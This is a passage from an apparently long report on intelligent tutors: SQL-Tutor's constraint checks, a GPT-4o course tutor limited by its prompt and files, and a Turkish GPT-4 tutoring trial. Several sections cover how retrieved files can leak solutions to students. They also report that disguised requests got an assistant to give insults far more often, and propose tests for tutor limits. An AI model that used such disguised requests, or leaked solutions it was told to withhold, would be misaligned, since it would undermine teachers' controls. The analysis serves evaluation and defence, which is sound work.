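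The best-known test of these tutors is a randomised trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I by the research organisation RAND. EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013) says the trial involved over 17,000 students at 147 schools. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the trial's funder, the Institute of Education Sciences, reports no significant difference in the first year. For the second year, it reports a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations in high schools, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. However, the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) counts neither year's overall result as statistically significant. The trial measured what students learned from the whole course, including the textbook and three days a week of ordinary lessons, and did not test the limit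 on what the software would accept or display.

That limit follows from how the program works. A model-tracing tutor without the test-case check accepts a step only if a correct rule generates it, and its messages come only from text that an author wrote. Students can't change this by rewording their input, so there is no refusal rate to estimate. But the design doesn't guarantee that the rules are correct or complete. If an author labelled Wrong sign as a correct rule by mistake, the tutor would accept 2*x* = 20 from every student who typed it. The tutor will also reject dividing by 2 first until someone writes a fourth rule.

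## SQL-Tutor, which checks answers against constraints

A teacher can recognize a wrong answer without knowing how the student reached it. If a child subtracts 65 from 324 and gets 341, the answer must be wrong, because subtracting a positive number always leaves a smaller one. In 1992 the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed building tutors on this idea. The domain model would consist of statements that are true of every correct answer, and the tutor would check whether the student's answer violated any of them.

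Tutors of the time usually diagnosed an error by reconstructing the faulty procedure behind it. The child above probably took the smaller digit from the larger in each column (5 − 4 = 1, then 6 − 2 = 4, then 3). Researchers compiled procedures like this into "bug libraries" through long studies of children's work. Ohlsson recalls in *Constraint-Based Modeling* (2015) that later research found a library compiled from one group of students didn't always fit another. A list of what is true of correct subtraction doesn't have that problem.

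The proposal came out of a theory of learning. Some children could tell that another person's arithmetic was wrong and still make errors of their own. Ohlsson explained this by proposing that people use their understanding of a subject mainly to evaluate a step they have tentatively taken, and seldom to choose the step. The group tested the theory on a computer simulation of a learner that could subtract single digits but had no procedure for longer numbers. Each time the simulation made an error, the researchers typed in a constraint, and it revised its rules so as not to break that constraint again. It eventually subtracted correctly, and the constraints it had received determined which of two school methods it learned. The next step was a computer tutor for human students.

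### Two constraints and a faulty query

A constraint is a pair of conditions, ⟨Cr, Cs⟩. The relevance condition Cr determines which answers the constraint applies to, and the satisfaction condition Cs must hold for those answers. An answer *a* violates the constraint if Cr(*a*) is true and Cs(*a*) is false. For subtraction, Cr could be "the student has subtracted a positive number" and Cs "the result is smaller than the starting number". The answer 341 violates this constraint. Both the correct answer, 259, and the wrong answer 241 satisfy it, so a tutor needs many constraints to separate right answers from wrong ones.

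Antonija Mitrovic, a computer scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, started work on the first such tutor at the end of 1995. SQL-Tutor gives practice in SQL, a language for requesting data from databases. Mitrovic's students found SQL hard, and database software didn't help them much. It returns a cryptic error message when a query is badly formed, and when a well-formed query requests the wrong data, it simply returns that data. No fixed procedure turns an English request into a query, and most requests have several correct queries, so it would have been difficult to write production rules for every way to reach an answer.

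Suppose a database has a table called `city` with columns for name, country and population, and an exercise asks for the names of Brazilian cities with more than a million people. The author stores one model solution:

`SELECT name FROM city WHERE country = 'Brazil' AND population > 1000000`

SQL-Tutor has two kinds of constraint. Syntax constraints check that a query is well formed, and semantic constraints compare it with the model solution. Simplified examples might look like this:

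| Kind | When this holds | This must hold too |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The query compares a text column with a word that isn't a column name | The word is in single quotes |
| Semantic | The model solution sets a lower limit on a number column | The query sets the same limit on the same column |

A student submits `SELECT name FROM city WHERE country = Brazil`. The tutor first tests two relevance conditions. Both hold because `country` is a text column, Brazil isn't the name of a column, and the model solution sets a lower limit on `population`. It then tests the two satisfaction conditions, which both fail. Each constraint has a message, so the student can learn that text needs quotation marks and that the query leaves out part of the request.

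Neither constraint mentions Brazil or cities, so both work for any exercise on any database. To add an exercise, an author needs only its text and one correct solution. According to Mitrovic and Ohlsson's *Implementing CBM* (2015), SQL-Tutor had 400 constraints in 1998 and more than 700 when they wrote the paper.

The semantic constraints also keep the tutor from accepting a blank answer. A blank answer contains no comparison, so the syntax constraint in the table never applies to it. SCHOLAR had the same problem with its test for a justified "no" when its memory was empty.

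SQL-Tutor also records each student's history with each constraint. When the student asks for a new exercise, it can choose one that involves constraints the student often breaks or hasn't encountered yet. The tutor therefore uses the constraints to guide the student through the syllabus as well as to mark answers.

### What the evaluations measured

Mitrovic and Ohlsson published the first evaluation in 1999, from a study the year before. Volunteers used SQL-Tutor, and the researchers recorded each occasion on which a constraint was relevant to a student's answer and whether the student broke it. They then plotted the probability of a violation against the number of earlier occasions, averaged over constraints and students. The curve followed a power law, the pattern that practice produces in many skills:

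P(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* counts the occasions, *A* is the probability of a violation on the first one, and *b* sets how fast that probability falls. With *A* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, a student would have a 30% chance of breaking a constraint on the first occasion and a 15% chance on the fourth.

A smooth curve is decent evidence that the constraints correspond to things students learn separately. If one constraint had combined several unrelated skills, practising one would have done little for the others, and violations would probably have fallen less regularly. But the curve doesn't show how much students learned from the tutor and how much from lectures over the same weeks.

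The students who used the tutor also scored 0.75 standard deviations higher in a later exam, enough to move an average student to about the 77th percentile. This is weak evidence that the tutor helped. Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal (2005), in *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms*, pointed out that the students had chosen to take part and that the evaluation gave no earlier scores for either group. Students who volunteer for extra database practice might well have done better without the tutor. A later study found a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations and had the same two weaknesses. Mitrovic and Ohlsson later described their first study as uncontrolled.

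In their 2015 review, Mitrovic and Ohlsson count 16 studies that confirmed SQL-Tutor's effectiveness. The more informative ones compare versions of the tutor. Its feedback can range from a simple right or wrong to the full solution. Students learned fastest when the feedback described the principle they had broken, which is some support for the teaching limits that schools now write into prompts. The original tutor commented only on errors. *The effect of positive feedback in a constraint-based intelligent tutoring system* describes a version that also confirmed correct steps, on the theory that students are often unsure of steps they got right. It reports that students using this version learned twice as fast.

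The developers ran much of this research themselves, and reviews by others cover intelligent tutors in general. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2017) found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching in 50 controlled evaluations, though the gain depended heavily on whether the test was local or standardised. *How Effective are Intelligent Tutoring Systems in Computer Science Education?* (Nesbit, Adesope and colleagues) found that tutors beat other teaching whether or not they modelled students' misconceptions. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues) found the same across subjects. These results fit Ohlsson's idea that a tutor can do without a bug library, but they don't settle the matter, because the reviews compared both kinds of tutor with other teaching and not with each other.

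Exam results are also weak evidence of how often a tutor misjudges an answer, because students could learn a lot of SQL from a program that occasionally accepted a bad query.

### Accepting or rejecting by default

The student in the example adds the quotation marks and the missing condition but joins the two conditions with the wrong word:

`SELECT name FROM city WHERE country = 'Brazil' OR population > 1000000`

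This query returns Brazilian cities of any size and large cities in any country. It satisfies both constraints in the table, so a tutor with only those two would accept it. To catch the error, the author has to add a third constraint that requires the student's query to join two conditions with AND whenever the model solution does.

*A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling* (Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin, 2003) describes this default as "innocent until proven guilty". A model-tracing tutor has the opposite default, which is why the three-rule equation tutor rejected *x* + 3 = 7, a correct step from 2*x* + 6 = 14. A constraint-based tutor for equations would accept that step with no extra work from its author. It would also accept the incorrect step 2*x* = 20 unless a constraint ruled it out, such as one requiring each new line to have the same solution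 as the original.

A model-tracing tutor that is missing a rule therefore tends to reject correct work, while a constraint-based tutor that is missing a constraint tends to accept incorrect work.

However, an existing constraint can be too narrow. Populations are whole numbers, so `population >= 1000001` is equivalent to `population > 1000000`. The semantic constraint in the table requires the limits to match, so a tutor that applied it literally would reject a correct query. Its author has to anticipate the many equivalent ways of writing a condition in SQL, which is much like anticipating methods for a cognitive tutor.

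Kodaganallur and colleagues, who had taught databases, found both errors when they tried SQL-Tutor. It accepted a query with OR where the exercise needed AND, and another that joined two tables on the wrong field. It also rejected a correct query of a kind they would expect from students. When they typed double quotation marks instead of single ones, they got six error messages. They hadn't used the tutor for long or tried to trick it. These few cases don't establish an error rate, but they show that SQL-Tutor still had gaps after several years of development and testing.

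A false rejection can be worse in a constraint-based tutor than in a model-tracing one, because the constraint's message describes a mistake the student hasn't made. A model-tracing tutor can just flag a step it doesn't recognise. Brent Martin, who co-wrote the 2003 comparison, had already examined misleading messages at length in a doctoral thesis.

### One tutor built both ways

Martin, Mitrovic and Kenneth Koedinger compared the two methods by rebuilding part of KERMIT, a constraint-based tutor for database design, with production rules. Students using KERMIT read a description of some data and draw a diagram of the things in it, their attributes and the relationships between them. One exercise describes students, who each have their own number, and the halls where some of them live, which all have different names. Koedinger, who had worked with Anderson on the cognitive tutors, wrote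 production rules for the simpler parts of the subject in about 20 hours, and the group called the result KERMIT-MT.

| | KERMIT | KERMIT-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model for the shared part | 23 constraints | 25 production rules |
| What an author supplies for a new exercise | Text with tagged phrases, and one ideal solution | Text, and a description of every relevant word |
| What the program checks | The diagram as it stands | Each action |
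| Methods a student may use | Any | Those the rules cover |
| Help available | What is wrong or missing | Also how to think about the next step |
| Response when nothing matches | Accepts | Rejects |

The similar totals are a little misleading. KERMIT's 23 constraints covered more kinds of attribute than the 25 rules did. But five of the rules determined when an exercise was finished, and KERMIT needed no equivalent because it treats an exercise as finished when the diagram violates no constraint.

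KERMIT-MT's longer preparation gave it more to teach with. A description such as the one about student halls leaves out background knowledge that the reader is supposed to have. KERMIT-MT's author had to write this knowledge down, so the tutor could distinguish a student who had misread the text from one who lacked the background. KERMIT couldn't do this because it had only the finished ideal solution.

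Mitrovic and colleagues thought most of the differences between the two methods were tendencies. An author can write constraints complete enough to solve problems, as Martin and Mitrovic did for SQL-Tutor, and the tutor can then give more advice. An author can also save time by writing production rules that only judge steps, but the tutor then can't give that advice. Under either method, giving students more help takes more work. Mitrovic and colleagues compared what the tutors were like to build and didn't measure which taught better.

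### The dispute over "buggy constraints"

Kodaganallur and colleagues at Seton Hall University belonged to neither research group. They also built two tutors for statistical hypothesis testing, one with each approach, and reached a less even-handed conclusion. A typical exercise asks whether a sample of household incomes is good enough evidence that the average income in a town exceeds $78,000. The final answer is either "reject the null hypothesis" or "do not reject the null hypothesis".

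Kodaganallur and colleagues first objected that a constraint-based tutor that sees only "do not reject" can check whether the answer is right but has no information to locate the student's mistake. An SQL query, by contrast, has many parts for constraints to check. To make constraints useful for statistics, they had to require students to enter intermediate results, which they thought brought the method of solution back in. They concluded that constraint-based modelling suits only subjects in which the answer itself contains plenty of information, whereas Mitrovic and colleagues had believed that it favoured no particular subject.

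The second objection was about explaining errors. For a sample of 2, 4 and 6, the squared distances from the mean add up to 8. The sample standard deviation divides that by *n* − 1, which is 2, and takes the square root, so the answer is 2. Many students divide by *n* instead and get about 1.63. A constraint requiring the correct value catches this error, but it gives the same response to 1.63 as to 500. Kodaganallur and colleagues therefore added a constraint that the answer must not equal the result of dividing by *n*, so that the tutor could tell the student "you divided by *n*". They called this a "buggy constraint" and argued that, to give equally specific help, a constraint-based tutor needs as many buggy constraints as a cognitive tutor needs error rules.

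Their figures on effort partly supported the other side. Encoding 43 constraints took 18 working days, and encoding the rules took about four months, but that included learning a new rule engine. Leaving that out, they estimated that a constraint took about as long as its corresponding rules, and that the extra effort in the model-tracing tutor went into planning the solution. They also found that 12 of their constraints were useless. One forbade a student who had chosen the *z* statistic from entering a *t* value, and they couldn't think of any reasoning that would lead a student to do so.

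Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2006), in *A Critique of Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal*, disputed many of these observations and conclusions. Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, in *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors*, rejected the critique and widened their criticism to constraint-based modelling in general. In 2015 Mitrovic and Ohlsson still listed as a misconception the idea that buggy constraints are needed, because constraints are meant to encode correct knowledge of the task.

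Both sides seem to be partly right. "The answer is not the result of dividing by *n*" is true of correct answers, except when all the values are equal and both formulas give zero, so it has the form of an ordinary constraint. But nobody would think of writing it without knowing that students divide by *n*. A tutor can detect errors without a study of students' mistakes, but it probably needs one to give each common mistake its own explanation.

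It is less clear how much those explanations help students learn. In the LISP tutor, they helped students correct mistakes at the first attempt but didn't raise final exam scores. If that result is typical, the explanations may make only a small difference to learning, even if Kodaganallur and colleagues were right that a constraint-based tutor can't easily match them. When they wrote, nobody had tested both kinds of tutor for the same subject with students, and they named this as the next step.

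### Which parts of a syllabus a program could check

In SQL-Tutor, a constraint is a test that a program runs on the student's answer, whereas in curriculum-constrained prompting it is an instruction to the tutor, such as "use only course content". With the prompt alone, no program checks the tutor's reply. SQL-Tutor's constraints can be wrong or incomplete, but the program tests every one of them on every submission, whatever the student writes.

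A school could in principle write constraints of the older kind for the model's replies. Ohlsson's idea suits the purpose rather well, since a constraint evaluates a tentative step without having to produce it. The model would draft a reply, and a program would test the draft before the student saw it. For the programming course with the even-number exercise, some of the constraints might be these:

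| Rule in the syllabus | When this holds | This must hold too |
|---|---|---|
| Don't give away solutions | The student hasn't solved the exercise, and the reply contains code | The code fails at least one of the exercise's tests |
| Use only techniques taught so far | The reply contains code | Every function and operator in it is on the list for that week |
| Set only official exercises | The reply refers to an exercise by number | The number is on the course's complete list |
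| Quote the material accurately | The reply contains a quotation from a course file | The file contains exactly those words |

Suppose the model drafts a hint with the expression `n & 1`, which picks out the last binary digit of a number. The operator `&` isn't on the week's list, so the second constraint stops the draft, which enforces one part of the source limit. But if the model writes "look at the last binary digit" in plain English, the draft contains no code, so the constraint doesn't apply and the hint goes through. Similarly, the first constraint stops a finished function but not a description so complete that the student only has to type the code. It would also miss a solution spread over two replies.

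The objection from Seton Hall about subjects with uninformative answers applies here in a slightly different form. A program can pick out and test parts of code, but a simple program can't extract the information in a prose hint, even though the hint may contain just as much for a student.

The full source limit is easy to write as a constraint. When a reply makes a claim about the subject, the course files must support that claim. Testing for that support is difficult because it requires judging whether two differently worded passages agree. A second language model could make that judgement, but its answer would also be a prediction and could be wrong. Most of the topic limit and much of the teaching limit are hard to test for the same reason, because deciding whether a question belongs to the course or whether a hint reveals too much also depends on meaning.

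A school could instead let through only replies that the program recognises, such as hints copied word for word from the course file. This would enforce the source limit completely, but the assistant would be little better than a program that prints stored hints.

SQL-Tutor accepts any answer that violates none of its constraints, so it misses errors that no constraint covers. Ohlsson considers it an open question how a developer can tell when a list of constraints is complete, and how complete it has to be for good tutoring. SQL-Tutor covers a subset of one SQL statement, and its developers were still adding constraints years after its first classroom use.

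## RockStartIT Tutor, a course assistant restricted by its prompt and files

RockStartIT offers online computing courses for school students, each built around a real-world problem. In "Save the Bees", students investigate why honeybee colonies collapse, build a website, analyse bee flight data and query a database about hives. Happe and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, built a tutor for this course. They tried to enforce a source limit, a topic limit and a teaching limit through a prompt and a set of files.

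### The files and the prompt

The tutor used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through the Assistants API, a service that stored an assistant's instructions, files and conversations for developers. The course content was in Markdown files, which are plain text with simple marks for headings. The headings served as tags that split each file into tasks, hints, explanations, solutions, motivation and misconceptions. Happe and colleagues report that the tag for solutions included the warning "nicht herausgeben!" ("do not show").

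The published system prompt is about 145 words long. Two of its clauses only set the style, and each of the others is part of one of the three limits.

| Clause, in short | Limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Help students with questions about the course "Rettet die Bienen!" ("Save the Bees!") | Topic | What to do with other questions |
| Be clear, concise, patient and encouraging, and explain more when necessary | None (style) | Where the extra explanation comes from |
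| Always and only use the knowledge base | Source | What to do when it has no answer |
| Only answer questions relevant to the course | Topic | What counts as relevant |
| Write in German, concisely, for students aged 14 to 16 | None (style) | |
| Never directly give a solution from the "Antworten" ("answers") part of the files, and offer tips and guiding questions instead | Teaching | Tasks that aren't in the files |

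The topic limit is vague because the course covers so much. A biology essay about bees has nothing to do with programming, but a model could reasonably classify it as relevant to a course called "Save the Bees".

A tutor can't follow the source limit literally. The sample file for the even-number task contains a hint about the modulo operator but no guiding questions, so if the tutor asks what is left over after dividing 7 by 2, it has made that question up. The developers were presumably happy with such questions and would have been less happy with a lesson on binary digits, but the prompt doesn't specify what the tutor may add to the material in its files.

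The teaching limit's clause about stored solutions doesn't cover similar tasks that are missing from the files. Suppose a student whose exercise is to check whether a number is even asks how to check whether it is *odd*. The files may have no such task, so the clause wouldn't apply. If the model replies with `n % 2 == 1`, the student only has to change the 1 to a 0 to finish the exercise. The source limit might prevent this if the model reads it strictly.

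### What happens when a student asks about even numbers

According to *Assistants File Search*, OpenAI's documentation for the search tool, the model chooses when to search the files. GPT-4o could therefore answer an easy question, such as how to find out whether a number is even, from memory without opening the course material.

If it does search, the tool rewrites the question as one or more queries and matches both keywords and embeddings. By default, it returns up to 20 passages of 800 tokens each, or roughly 600 English words. Happe and colleagues don't mention changing these defaults.

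The sample file is much shorter than 800 tokens, so the task, hint, explanation and solution would all fit in one passage. Any search that found the hint would also return the solution, `def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0`. The real course files are probably longer, but 20 passages can hold up to 16,000 tokens, which may well be enough for a whole module. GPT-4o would then have the solution in its input, along with two instructions not to reveal it, one in the file and one in the system prompt.

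The warning can also get separated from the solution, because the tool splits files by length and ignores headings. Neighbouring passages overlap by 400 tokens. In a long file, a solutions heading near token 390 would appear in the first passage, but the second would start just after it and contain only the solutions. If the search returned the second passage without the first, the model would receive the answers with no label. Nobody has reported this in the RockStartIT Tutor, but the default settings allow it.

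*EduGuard* (2026) compares a programming tutor of the same name with a basic retrieval system. In one exchange, a student demanded the full code for a lab exercise, and the basic system returned nearly complete code taken from the retrieved lab instructions. This single illustrative example shows that retrieved text can leak, but not how often it does.

The obvious remedy is to leave the solutions out. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o tutor built this way for a university cybersecurity course. The model received the student's latest file and recent commands but had no access to a solution. This approach would help more with questions whose answers depend on the course, such as what a particular set of hive data shows, than with the even-number task, which GPT-4o can solve by itself.

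Removing the solutions also has a drawback. One participant in the RockStartIT study liked that the tutor explained why their answers were wrong, and a model can do that more reliably when it is given the correct answer.

The three limits therefore depend almost entirely on GPT-4o following instructions. The files help with the source limit, because a model is more likely to use course material that is in its input. But no program checks the reply against the files the way SQL-Tutor checks a student's query.

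### The described steps and the published prompt

Happe and colleagues describe a more elaborate process, in which the system first classifies what the student wants from each message, such as clarification or help with a task. It then filters the course content by tag, retrieves the matching sections, and builds a reply suited to the type of question. A question about a task gets a hint first, and a question about a concept gets an explanation followed by an analogy.

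They attribute all of this to prompt engineering, so apparently no separate program handled any of the steps. But the published prompt has no instructions to classify anything, give hints before explanations, or use analogies, and it names only one section of the files, "Antworten". GPT-4o may well have done some of this without instructions, since it is a sensible way to answer, but then the design didn't ensure it.

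The second step can't have been a strict filter with this tool. OpenAI listed filtering by custom metadata before a search as a feature the tool still lacked, and the tags were headings inside the files rather than metadata. The model could have put the word "hint" in its query to favour passages with that heading, but the tool would still have returned the whole passage, even if it also contained the solution.

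A longer prompt might explain the mismatch. The team's post, *From Prompting to Architecting*, presents a nine-part template as the system prompt of the tutor in the study. The template fills several gaps in the short version by instructing the model to admit when the course material has no answer, consult an overview file to pick a chapter, treat each tag differently, and refuse when a user asks it to ignore the rules. It also refers to "trend-based support logic" outside the prompt, which gives more hints to students who ask for help more often. The published study doesn't describe any program that does this.

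An outsider therefore can't tell which prompt the participants used, though even the longer one could only make good behaviour more likely.

The post also describes the limits of such instructions more openly than the study does. According to the post, a model easily overrides vague instructions such as "don't give the solution". The post says the tutor cannot give solutions away, "at least not so frequently". It sounds as if the team saw the tutor give some solutions away, though the post gives no count.

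### What thirteen people thought of it

Six of the evaluation's 13 participants were teachers or trainee teachers, and the other seven took the role of learners. The course is for students aged 14 to 16, but the learners' average age was 23.7. Happe and colleagues describe the group as mostly male university students and trainee teachers. Participants used the tutor once, for 30 to 45 minutes, and could ask it anything.

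Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard way to predict adoption of a tool from how useful and easy to use people find it. Scores ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the tutor | All | Teachers | Learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is easy to use overall | 4.62 | 4.50 | 4.71 |
| It responded reliably to my inputs | 4.08 | 4.50 | 3.71 |
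| It does what I want without issues | 3.77 | 3.67 | 3.86 |
| It can meaningfully support learners with tasks | 3.69 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| I would intend to use it | 3.85 | 3.83 | 3.86 |

People found RockStartIT Tutor easy to use, but their views of its usefulness were more mixed. The learners were less impressed than Happe and colleagues suggest. The researchers write that most items scored above 4 among learners, but only 4 of the 12 learner averages in their results were above 4, and all four were about ease of use.

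With seven learners, the averages are also sensitive to individual answers. One person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would move the average by 0.57. The learners' reliability ratings had a standard deviation of 1.38, so at least one of the seven must have disagreed that the tutor was reliable.

Even a perfect reliability score wouldn't show that the limits held. A participant who asked what colony collapse disorder is and got a good definition would probably call the answer reliable. But GPT-4o could also define the term from its training, so the rating wouldn't show whether the source limit held. Some students were also frustrated when the tutor wouldn't give direct answers, and they may have rated it lower because the teaching limit was working.

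The conversations would have been much better evidence, but the team kept no interaction logs. Some participants may have asked about football or demanded a solution, and nobody can now tell how often they did or what reply they got. The team could also have checked replies against the files, because OpenAI's service let developers retrieve the passages behind an answer.

Such a short session might not have tested the teaching limit much anyway. In the cybersecurity course, Tompkins and colleagues classified 142,526 messages from 309 students and found that 3.5% asked directly for a solution. If the 13 RockStartIT participants sent 20 messages each and asked for solutions at the same rate, the study would have included about nine such requests.

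### Two claims that the evaluation didn't test

Happe and colleagues claim that confining replies to the knowledge base "eliminates hallucinations" (false or invented statements). They also write that the tutor "neither drifted off-topic" nor overwhelmed students. These claims are about the tutor's replies, which the study did not measure. It reports no set of off-topic questions or requests designed to extract solutions, and no comparison of replies with the course files.

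The first claim also conflicts with a more believable statement elsewhere in the same study, that repeated adjustments to the prompt *reduced* hallucination.

Letting a model search uploaded files doesn't eliminate false answers, as an earlier test of the same OpenAI service showed. For *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024), four students wrote 150 questions about a university AI course, including some that the course documents couldn't answer, for which the right reply was "I don't know". The Assistants service with GPT-3.5 passed only 31.3% of the questions, and graders judged 16.5% of its failures potentially harmful to students. These figures are a poor guide to how often the RockStartIT Tutor went wrong, because GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-4o, and Taneja and colleagues suspected that badly formatted text from PDF files made the search worse.

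The claim that the tutor stays on topic is quite plausible for the people in the study. They were cooperative adults exploring a course about bees for 45 minutes, and they may rarely have prompted GPT-4o to go off topic. Fasolino's experiment with the Llama model also showed that a prompt can make a model decline requests very consistently. But the tutor's behaviour in this easy setting is weak evidence of how it would behave with a class of 15-year-olds who want to finish their homework.

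Happe and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses, including the small and unrepresentative sample, the single short session, the missing logs and the testing of a standalone prototype outside the RockStartIT platform. They also didn't measure whether people trusted the tutor too much or too little. They don't list the lack of any test of the tutor's limits, which is the most important omission for a school that wants to rely on those limits.

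### What the design does well

The approach is cheap and simple. Developers don't have to train a model or write production rules, which saves much of the work that went into older tutors. OpenAI's *Assistants API (v2) FAQ* lists a storage price of $0.10 per gigabyte per day, with the first gigabyte free, and a course made of text files would rarely reach a gigabyte. A school would still pay for each use of the model. Happe and colleagues don't report the running cost or how long the files took to prepare.

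Teachers can also read and edit the content without knowing how to program. If students keep misunderstanding the hint about the modulo operator, a teacher can rewrite it in the file. In a cognitive tutor, changing the method taught might require someone who can write a new rule. But while teachers can inspect what goes into the model, they can't read all its replies in advance.

The tutor can also respond to difficulties nobody planned for. Teachers in the study thought its ability to handle spelling mistakes would help students who struggle with reading or writing. Participants liked being able to ask questions without fear of being judged. Both these benefits and the problems with restricting the tutor come from the general model.

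### The service has closed

The tutor can no longer run as described because OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, as its *Assistants migration guide* confirms. OpenAI had announced the closure a year earlier, before the first version of the study appeared in December 2025. The tutor also used GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the first version of that model to shut down on 23 October 2026, but Happe and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

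The developers can move the prompt and files to the Responses API, the replacement service, and use a newer model. The newer model will probably follow the prompt better, but they would have to test that, because any results from GPT-4o apply only to GPT-4o.

The move does offer one improvement, because the new search tool can filter results by file metadata, according to OpenAI's documentation, *File search*. A school could put the solutions in separate files, label those files "solution" and have its software exclude them from searches while students work on the exercises. The software would then enforce the "do not show" rule for the stored text, whatever the student typed. This wouldn't work with the original layout, because the filter applies to whole files and the solutions shared a file with the hints. Even with separate files, the model could still work out easy solutions by itself.

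### A test that would support the claims

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) sets numerical standards for a tutor of this kind. Under deliberate pressure, no solution code may reach the student, and at least 95% of replies must stay within the permitted level of help. For honest requests, a checker may send back at most 5% of replies for revision and may block none. Pisan includes the last standard because students who are refused too often go back to an ordinary chatbot.

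A test of the RockStartIT Tutor would need standards like these for all three limits:

| Limit | What to ask | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Plain off-topic questions and disguised requests | The tutor declines |
| Topic | Ordinary questions about the course | The tutor answers |
| Source | Questions the model can answer from memory but the files can't | The tutor replies that the course material doesn't cover this |
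| Source | Questions the files answer, including some details invented for the test | Every factual claim matches the files |
| Teaching | Repeated requests for each stored solution | No working code, and no description complete enough to copy |
| Teaching | Honest requests for help with the same tasks | A useful hint |

The invented details make the source limit much easier to check. Suppose the testers change a course file so that a fictional hive has 4,317 bees. The model can't have learned this number in training, so a correct answer must have come from the file. The questions in the third row test the opposite case, such as whether the tutor brings up binary digits when they appear nowhere in the files. As in Fasolino's test, the testers would first confirm that the model can answer these questions without the files.

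Evaluations should score disguised requests separately from direct ones. When Taneja and colleagues asked the Assistants service for insults, it declined 68% of the time, but only 5% of the time after they worked the requests into questions about the course.

A program could check the code in the replies by running it against the exercise's tests. People would have to judge the prose, preferably two working separately. The testers should ask each question several times, since the replies can vary. They should also repeat the test with the files in place but the restrictive clauses removed from the prompt. If the tutor did equally well without the clauses, they would not be what kept it within its limits.

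Finally, students of the right age should use the tutor in ordinary lessons, with consent to keep the logs. A researcher could read every message from a group as small as the one in the study.

A test with more questions can support a stronger claim. If a tutor declined all of 100 independent off-topic questions, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a tutor that fails 3% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of making no mistakes (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 300 questions and no failures, the same calculation gives about 1%. No test of this kind could justify the word "eliminates", but it would be useful for a school to know that the failure rate is below 1%.

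## GPT Base and GPT Tutor in a Turkish high school

The RockStartIT study recorded what 13 people thought of a tutor with a teaching limit in its prompt. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured how such a limit affects students' results, using a field experiment with nearly a thousand mathematics students at one large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The journal version appeared in 2025 under the more careful title *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

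About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. The students then worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. For every exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem on the same idea. Outside graders marked the practice work and the exam, and both counted towards the students' grades.

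The groups differed only in the practice period. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. The other classes also had laptops with a chat program that ran GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Some of these classes used GPT Base, a plain assistant, and the rest used GPT Tutor. The two programs looked identical to students and differed only in their prompts.

### Two prompts for the same problem

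In one 11th-grade problem, students must find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. GPT Base's prompt included this problem and directed the model to help the student through it. The prompt also directed the model to follow the student's instructions carefully, so the model was supposed to give the answer to a student who demanded it.

GPT Tutor's prompt was much longer than GPT Base's. The researchers wrote a template with general teaching rules, and teachers at the school supplied the solution and the common mistakes for each problem. Most of the prompt's parts have a counterpart in the older tutors.

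| Part of GPT Tutor's prompt | Content for this problem | Counterpart in an older tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Find the slope, 2/3; give the new line the same slope; write *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2); simplify | A recorded path in an example-tracing tutor |
| Common mistake | If the student gives the slope as 2, warn that the equation isn't in slope–intercept form | An error rule and its message |
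| Accepted answers | 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0 or any equivalent equation | A constraint on the finished answer |
| Opening hint | Ask what the student knows about the slopes of parallel lines | A hint written by the author |
| Teaching rules | Ask to see the student's work, start with as little help as possible, never give the full solution | GUIDON's teaching rules |

Each prompt is a small domain model written in prose. Like a recording in an example-tracing tutor, it covers a single problem, so the 57 practice problems needed 57 prompts. But it works better when a student uses a method nobody wrote down. Suppose a student starts at (−2, 3), moves three to the right and two up to reach (1, 5), and finds the line through those two points. The method is valid but isn't in the prompt. An example-tracing tutor would reject it, while GPT-4 could well have recognised it as valid.

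A program can check work against a recorded path, but GPT-4 received the teachers' solution only as text, and no software checked anything against it. A reply that praised a wrong equation or wrote out the right one would therefore reach the student unchecked.

No software checked the prompt either. The published prompt for the line problem begins by describing the student as learning about conditional propositions, a topic in logic. The phrase was presumably left over from another lesson. GPT-4 probably handled the error, since the correct problem followed a few lines later.

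The teaching limit also has a weakness. The prompt allows a hint to include the next step beyond the student's own work, and the third step of the solution, *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), is already an equation of the line. A student who kept saying they were stuck could therefore get the answer in pieces, with each hint arguably within the rules. The cognitive tutors had the same problem with their last hints and followed them with another exercise on the same rule, a purpose the exam served in the Turkish trial.

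The prompt also set a topic limit by instructing GPT-4 to discuss nothing unrelated to the problem. It set no source limit, so GPT-4 could explain slopes using any method.

### Practice and exam scores

Bastani and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusted for students' previous grades, the teacher and the grader, among other things.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
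| Control classes, average | 0.284 | 0.321 |
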